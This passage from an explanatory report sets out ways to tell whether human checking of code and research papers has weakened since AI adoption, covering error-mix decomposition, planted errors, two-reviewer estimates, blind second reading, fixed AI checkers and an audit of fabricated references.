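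Small numbers are a serious limitation. With 500 errors behind each of the four percentages, chance could move the result by about 9 points in either direction, so a drop of 7 points would not be convincing. A company would need about 1,600 errors behind each percentage to have a good chance of detecting a drop of that size, and few find that many in a comparable set of work.

Sometimes a change affects everyone, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the order to double output applied to every engineer. An analyst could still compare reviewers whose workload tripled with those whose workload hardly changed. If overload caused the rise, early discovery should fall most among the reviewers whose workload grew most. There is no obvious reason why a new reporting rule or a company-wide tool would produce that pattern.

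Even a well-designed comparison shows only that the teams with AI agents became slower at finding errors. Their reviewers may have checked less well, or the agents may have let the teams take on harder work. To distinguish these possibilities, the analyst has to compare errors of equal difficulty.

### Separating the mix of errors from the speed of discovery

Most records contain both easy and hard errors. In Smackerel of Opinion's count of kernel repairs, the median repair took 151 days, but the slowest 10% took more than three and a half years. If every bug had the same constant discovery rate and the median were still 151 days, only about 0.3% would take that long.

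Suppose that easy errors take half a year to find on average, both before and after a company adopts AI. Hard errors take 3 years before and 3.5 years after, and their share of all errors rises from 20% to 40%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard errors | 20% | 40% |
| Mean latency, easy errors | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Mean latency, hard errors | 3.0 years | 3.5 years |
| Mean latency, all errors | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |

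The overall mean rises by 0.7 years. To find how much of that comes from the mix, the analyst multiplies the change in the share of hard errors by the gap between hard and easy errors, using the average of the hard errors' two latencies (3.25 years):

(0.4 − 0.2) × (3.25 − 0.5) = 0.55 years

To find how much comes from slower discovery, the analyst multiplies the change in the latency of hard errors by the average of their two shares (30%):

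0.3 × (3.5 − 3.0) = 0.15 years

The two parts add up to 0.7. If the analyst changed the mix first and the latency second, the parts would be 0.5 and 0.2. In the opposite order, they would be 0.6 and 0.1. Averaging the results from both orders avoids an arbitrary choice between them.

So about four-fifths of the rise comes from a composition effect and only a fifth from slower discovery. Whether the composition effect is a problem depends on why the share of hard errors doubled. If it doubled because AI-written programs are harder to follow, the rise reflects relative erosion. If it doubled because a new automatic check now stops most easy errors before release, the company is better off. The number of hard errors per program would help distinguish these explanations, because it rises in the first case and stays the same in the second.

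The remaining 0.15 years could also arise without weaker checking. Suppose the hard errors are of two kinds, one taking 2 years to find and the other 4. If they start out equally common, their mean latency is 3 years. If the slower kind then grows to three-quarters of the total, the mean rises to 3.5 years, although people find each kind as fast as ever. A finer classification would attribute the whole 0.15 years to the change in mix. If the means come from figures grouped by discovery year, slower growth in errors or longer use can also raise the latency within a kind.

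The choice of categories matters a great deal. The reason for retraction is a sensible category, and retraction records usually give it. According to the blog post *The long persistence of retracted 'zombie' papers* (2026), Joëts and Mignon studied 25,480 retracted papers and found an average time to retraction of 1,045 days. Problems in the data took longest, and problems with references or peer review took the least time. The post suggests that a reader can spot bad references quickly, while somebody may have to repeat an analysis to discover bad data.

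A category is safe to use only if it was settled when the error was made. Who fixes a bug is settled later and depends partly on how long the bug takes to find, because authors leave. In Qu's follow-up, kernel bugs fixed by their own authors had lasted 0.88 years on average, and those fixed by someone else had lasted 2.59. If the share fixed by their own authors fell from about 30% to 10%, and these two averages stayed the same, the overall mean would rise from 2.1 years to 2.4. But a general slowdown in discovery would also reduce that share, and the calculation would then wrongly attribute part of the slowdown to a change in the mix of bugs.

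For the same reason, an analyst can't define hard errors as those that took a long time to find. It would be better to have experts judge each error's difficulty from the work itself, without knowing its date or how long the error went unnoticed. That would take a lot of time, and experts who already know where an error is may underestimate how hard it was to see.

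## Tests that measure human checking directly

A company can test its reviewers directly instead of inferring how well they work from the dates of old errors. It can plant errors for them to find, have two of them review the same work separately, or have fresh readers go over work that already passed. It can also run the same automatic checker over work from every year. This doesn't test the reviewers, but it is useful because it shows how many errors the work contains.

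### Planted errors

The tester puts known errors into work waiting for review and counts how many the reviewers catch. This gives an estimate of *q*, the share of errors that reviewers catch before release.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with the idea of planting errors in a program to estimate how many real ones it contains. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and find 21 real ones, the program probably had about 30 real errors, of which 9 remain.

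The test needs many planted errors. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, their rate is 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, the tester needs about 356 planted errors in each period. A large company could plant that many. The software company where AI doubled each programmer's output averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so planting an error in 3% of them would produce 356 in less than two months. Reviewers with a 70% catch rate would approve about 107 of those errors, so the tester has to keep a list and remove every one before release.

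The errors also have to be equally hard in both periods, but reviewers shouldn't see the same error twice. One solution is to prepare a single pool of about 700 errors and choose at random which half to use first. Planting them in the same old programs each time tests for absolute erosion, while using whatever the company now produces also picks up relative erosion.

Airports have by far the most experience with this test. Their software projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of passengers' bags, and a screener who presses the alarm button learns immediately whether the threat was fake. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle behind the test to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who was writing about the efficiency of radar operators and industrial inspectors in 1964.

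*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was luck. This held only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them, because you can't tell from the scores who is better when nearly everyone catches nearly everything.

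For decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. They estimate that reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 images per screener, using a formula that predicts how reliability grows with test length. A company that only wants to know whether its reviewers as a group are getting worse can pool their results and use far fewer images per person.

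The main weakness of these tests is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 fake threats, and their ratings implied that 34% of such images looked wrong in some way. Sometimes the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or the scene was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The problem was much more common for threats projected onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto bags (8%).

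Even so, screeners' scores on the fake threats seem to reflect their ability to detect real ones. Buser and colleagues also had the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle actual prohibited items through the checkpoint, and the scores predicted how screeners did. But they cite an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a modest correlation (0.31) in one set of data and none in another.

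Planted errors in AI-written work could go out of date faster than pictures of guns. If real errors become subtler while the planted ones stay the same, reviewers will keep catching 70% of the planted errors while missing more of the real ones. The tester therefore has to keep adding new errors to the pool, and should report results for the old and new ones separately so that a change in the pool isn't mistaken for a change in the reviewers' performance.

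The best test errors are probably real ones that people found late, put back into a copy of the original work. AI can also generate errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two AI models rewrite passages of machine-learning papers so that one of each paper's central claims no longer held. After filtering out trivial changes, they had 713 flawed versions. This method takes little human effort, but the errors a model makes on request may not look like those it makes by accident.

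Planting errors also changes how people check. Airports project fake threats partly to offset people's tendency to miss rare targets. At the airport in the Buser study, 2.9% of images contained a fake threat, and screeners knew the system was monitoring them. Reviewers who expect planted errors will probably read more carefully. That is good for the company, but their catch rate would then overstate how well they check when they don't expect planted errors. The tester should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every planted error.

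### Two independent reviewers

A tester can estimate how many errors a piece of work contains by having two reviewers read it without any contact with each other, then comparing their lists of errors. Wildlife biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, tag them, put them back and count how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so presumably found about half of all the errors there are. If 30 is half, the total is 60. In general, the estimate is

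(found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

which here is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. The same lists also show how good each reviewer is. The second caught 20 of the first's 40 errors (50%), and the first caught 20 of the second's 30 (67%). Repeating the exercise on similar work a few years later would show whether those rates had fallen, without anybody planting anything.

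The estimate of 60 is uncertain by about 10 in either direction, and the uncertainty would be much larger with a smaller overlap. In an example from the 1977 report, a program has 100 errors, and the two debuggers find 20 and 25. If 5 errors are on both lists, the estimate is 100, which is correct. With 4 it is 125, and with 6 it is 83. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* also gives a variant that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which at least avoids dividing by zero when the lists don't overlap.

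The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find, so its estimate is too low for real errors, which vary in difficulty. For example, a program might have 40 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 40 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each reviewer would find about 40 errors, and about 33 would be on both lists. The estimate would then be 49, although the program has 80. Separate estimates for the easy and hard errors would be correct on average, if the tester could tell which were which. The estimate is too high if the reviewers use different techniques or look in different places, because that makes the overlap too small.

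*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared the predictions of several capture-recapture models with the defects that actually remained after real software inspections. It found that accuracy depended strongly on the number of reviewers and improved when there were more of them.

A more serious difficulty arises if both reviewers use the same AI assistant. It will point out the same errors to both of them, so their lists will overlap for a reason unrelated to the total number of errors. Suppose the two reviewers still find 40 and 30 errors, but now 28 are on both lists. The estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 28, or about 43. They have found 42 different errors between them, so only one appears to be left, but if the program contains 60, then 18 are left.

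Their apparent catch rates also rise, to 70% and 93%, even though neither reviewer found any more errors. A company would see this misleading improvement just as it adopted AI assistants, when it most needs to know how well its people check.

The tester could try to correct for this by setting aside the errors that the assistant pointed out. If the assistant supplied 26 of the 28 shared errors, the two reviewers are left with 14 and 4 errors, with 2 in common. The estimate for the rest is 14 × 4 / 2 = 28, for a total of 54, which is much closer to 60. But this estimate depends on an overlap of only two errors. If the overlap had been one or three, the total would have been 82 or 45. A better test would have at least one of the reviewers work without the assistant.

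Independent reviewers may already be hard to find. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, cite an analysis by the company Pangram which found that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI, against the conference's rules. If those reviews were spread at random, 38% of all pairs of reviewers would include at least one that was entirely AI, and comparing their lists wouldn't measure human checking. At the software company where output doubled, AI reviewers covered most pull requests, so two people reading the same change would usually see the same AI comments.

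### Blind second reading

A rise in latency poses a question that breast screening programmes have long faced in another form. Some women develop breast cancer between a clear screening result and their next appointment. Either the radiologists missed something on the earlier X-ray, or there was nothing on it to see. To find out which, other radiologists reread the earlier images.

The second readers sort the images into three main groups. Some show nothing suspicious, because the cancer had not yet grown or because it doesn't show up on an X-ray. Others show only faint signs that most radiologists wouldn't have acted on. The rest show a cancer that the first readers should have caught. The shares vary between programmes and depend on how strictly the second readers judge, but as a rough rule, more than half of the images show nothing suspicious, and the remainder divide about evenly between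 the other two groups.

The second readers must not know which women developed cancer. People who know there is a tumour, and roughly where it is, tend to see it in images they would otherwise have passed as normal. Organisers therefore mix the images with those of women who stayed healthy.

A software company could run much the same test on errors found after release. It would take the original changes, as the first reviewers saw them, and mix them with an equal number in which nobody has found an error. Three reviewers who had never seen any of the changes would each read the whole set, with the same tools and about as much time as the first reviewers had. If at least two of them find an error, the first reviewers probably should have found it. If none of them does, a competent person probably couldn't have found it in the time available.

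This table shows how the results might look, in escaped errors per 10,000 changes:

| Second readers who find the error | Earlier period | Later period, if reviewers check less well | Later period, if the work is harder to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| One | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| None | 55 | 55 | 145 |
| Total | 100 | 160 | 200 |

More errors escape in both later periods, and average latency could rise by the same amount in each. But when reviewers check less well, most of the additional errors are ones that a fresh reader notices, whereas when the work has become harder, most are ones that nobody notices. This test is the clearest way to separate errors that people missed from errors they could not have seen. It would also need only about 75 escaped errors from each period to have a good chance of detecting the rise in the missed share from 25% to 47%.

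The biggest weakness is that the second readers may have got worse too. If every reviewer in the company has lost the same skill, the second readers will miss the same errors as the first, and the test will wrongly classify those errors as impossible to see. This is probably a greater danger with AI than it was in radiology, because a whole profession could adopt the same tools within a couple of years.

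As a safeguard, the test can include old changes containing errors that reviewers caught at the time. If today's readers catch fewer of these errors each time the company repeats the test, that is evidence that human checking has eroded in absolute terms. The trend matters more than the first result because some of the original reviewers were lucky, so equally good readers today would still miss some of the errors.

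Second readers also know less than the first reviewers did. A radiologist has the whole image, but a second reader of a program can't ask its author what a line is for, as the first reviewers could. Some errors that the first reviewers could have caught will therefore seem impossible to see.

The test also includes only errors that somebody eventually found, so it misses those that are still undetected. A company could have people re-read a random sample of changes that passed review, but this is slow. If 2% of changes contain an escaped error and the readers catch 60% of those, they would have to re-read 1,000 changes to find 12 errors.

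### One checker for every year

The fourth approach is to run one unchanged automatic checker over work from many years, as GitHub did with CodeQL. AI models have made this possible for work that older tools couldn't read, such as scientific papers.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built such a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5. One model looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty proofs and numbers in the text that contradict a table. A second model goes through the list and removes the false alarms. The researchers ran it on 2,500 papers from two machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS and ICLR) and a journal (TMLR):

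| | Earliest papers | Mistakes per paper | Mistakes per paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2021 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| ICLR | 2018 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| TMLR | 2022–2023 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Most of the mistakes were minor. The researchers checked 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of those on average. If both rates apply to all the papers, NeurIPS papers had about 5.3 mistakes each in 2021 and 8.2 in 2025, more than the reported numbers. The rise is still 55% if the checker was equally good on papers from every year.

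The checker may not have been equally accurate on older and recent papers. It used GPT-5, whose training data ends in September 2024, and had no search tool. It caught one paper overstating the size of a dataset a hundredfold only because the correct figure was in its training data. It would have missed a similar mistake about a dataset from 2025, which would make recent papers look better than they are. Outdated knowledge could also make recent papers look worse, since users of the Google tool that Jayaram and colleagues describe complained that it sometimes raised false objections for this reason. NeurIPS also began to require appendices in the main file in 2024–2025, so there was more text to check. That can't explain the whole rise, because the number of mistakes also grew when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of each paper.

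The finding that 60% of planted errors were caught is uncertain, as is the result of any test with planted errors. GPT-5 located only 39.1% of the errors that Xi and colleagues planted, even with ten guesses per paper. Their test was harder because each error had to undermine a main claim and the model had to point to the right passage, but the result still suggests that a checker's success rate depends heavily on which errors are planted.

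Even a perfect count of the errors in published papers would depend on how many mistakes authors make as well as on how many are removed before publication. If authors make 10 mistakes in a typical draft, and they and the reviewers remove 62% of them, 3.8 remain. That number can rise to 5.9 because people now remove only 41%, or because authors now make 15.5 mistakes per draft and people still remove 62%. Bianchi and colleagues studied only published papers, so their figures fit both explanations equally well. The figures also don't measure how long anyone takes to find the mistakes after publication.

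An analyst who has the drafts can do better by running the checker on each draft and on the final version. The share of a draft's mistakes that are missing from the final version is a fair estimate of the share people removed, at least for the kinds of mistake the checker can detect.

The checker has to stay the same across years. Jayaram and colleagues tested two ways of using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 known errors from mathematics and computer science papers. The model found 55.2% of the errors when it read each paper in one go, and 89.7% when it was part of a larger system that splits a paper into sections and checks each one in depth. If an analyst used the simple version for 2021 and the larger system for 2025, a count of 3.8 mistakes per paper would grow to about 6.2 without any change in the papers. That increase is slightly larger than the rise at NeurIPS.

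The results of this approach will also get harder to interpret as authors start using similar checkers. Google's tool had already reviewed more than 4,700 submissions to two conferences by early 2026. As authors correct the mistakes these tools find, a fixed checker will find fewer mistakes in newer papers, even if people are no better at finding the ones the tools miss.

### Fabricated references

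In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit of a simpler kind of error. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues looked for references to papers that don't exist. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers. If a cited title didn't appear in any of four large databases, they counted the reference as fabricated. They found 4,046, in 2,810 papers:

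| Published in | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

That is a tenfold rise in the share of papers affected. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* gives a rise of more than twelvefold, because it counts hallucinated references rather than papers, and some papers have several.

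The true rise may have been steeper than the audit measured. The audit had a precision of 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged were probably false alarms, or roughly 1.5 for every 10,000 papers. In 2023 it flagged only about 4 references per 10,000 papers. If the false alarms were spread evenly over the years, they made up more than a third of the 2023 total and hardly any of the 2026 total. As Practical Neurology points out, the researchers estimated precision but not recall, so the number of fabricated references the audit missed is unknown.

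Unlike a flaw in a proof, a fabricated reference is no harder to catch than it was ten years ago, because anyone can look up the title. So complexity can't explain why reviewers missed these errors. One possible explanation is that reviewers have become careless.

More likely, reviewers never checked references much, and authors now submit far more fake ones. CIDRAP reports earlier findings that about one in four references in medical journals contains an error, and that 30% to 69% of the references AI models produce on biomedical topics are fabricated. If reviewers ignored reference lists in 2023 and still do, a tenfold increase in fake references in drafts would lead to the same increase in print. Topaz and colleagues mention other possible causes, including more activity by paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers.

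The audit also provides rare data on latent errors. The Decoder reports that publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers, leaving only about 45 with any response. This figure is hard to convert into a discovery rate, because most of the papers were recent and someone may have noticed a fake reference without the publisher acting on it. But an analyst could estimate *h* directly by keeping such a list private for a year and then counting how many of the errors other people had noticed. This would be hard to defend for known fabrications in the medical literature, but a company could reasonably do it with harmless errors in its own documents.

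### What to run first on a small budget

An analyst with little money should start with the fixed checker. Bianchi and colleagues put the cost at less than $0.50 per paper, so checking 1,000 old and new artifacts of similar length would cost under $500, and someone would need a few days to confirm a sample of the results. The checker works on existing material and shows whether newer work contains more errors of the kinds it can detect. It also lists errors nobody had found before, which are useful for the second reading.

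The blind second reading should come next because it answers the main question and doesn't require the company to have prepared anything. If three readers each review 75 escaped errors from each of two periods, plus an equal number of other changes, they will do 900 readings, which at 15 minutes each is 225 hours of skilled work. A first attempt with one reader would take 75 hours and might already show a large difference, though it couldn't separate the borderline cases from the clear ones.

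Planted errors can't show how well reviewers checked in the past, so the first round only provides a baseline. The company learns whether its reviewers have changed since then by repeating the test a year or two later. A small batch is therefore worth planting early, even before the second reading is finished. Fifty errors are enough for a rough baseline, and the company can add more if other evidence suggests a problem.

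Comparing two reviewers' lists comes last, unless the company already has two people review the same work. In that case it takes almost no extra work, because the reviewers only need to write down what they find before they talk to each other or see any AI comments. If the company can't hide the AI comments from at least one reviewer, it should skip this test, since the result would probably be too optimistic.
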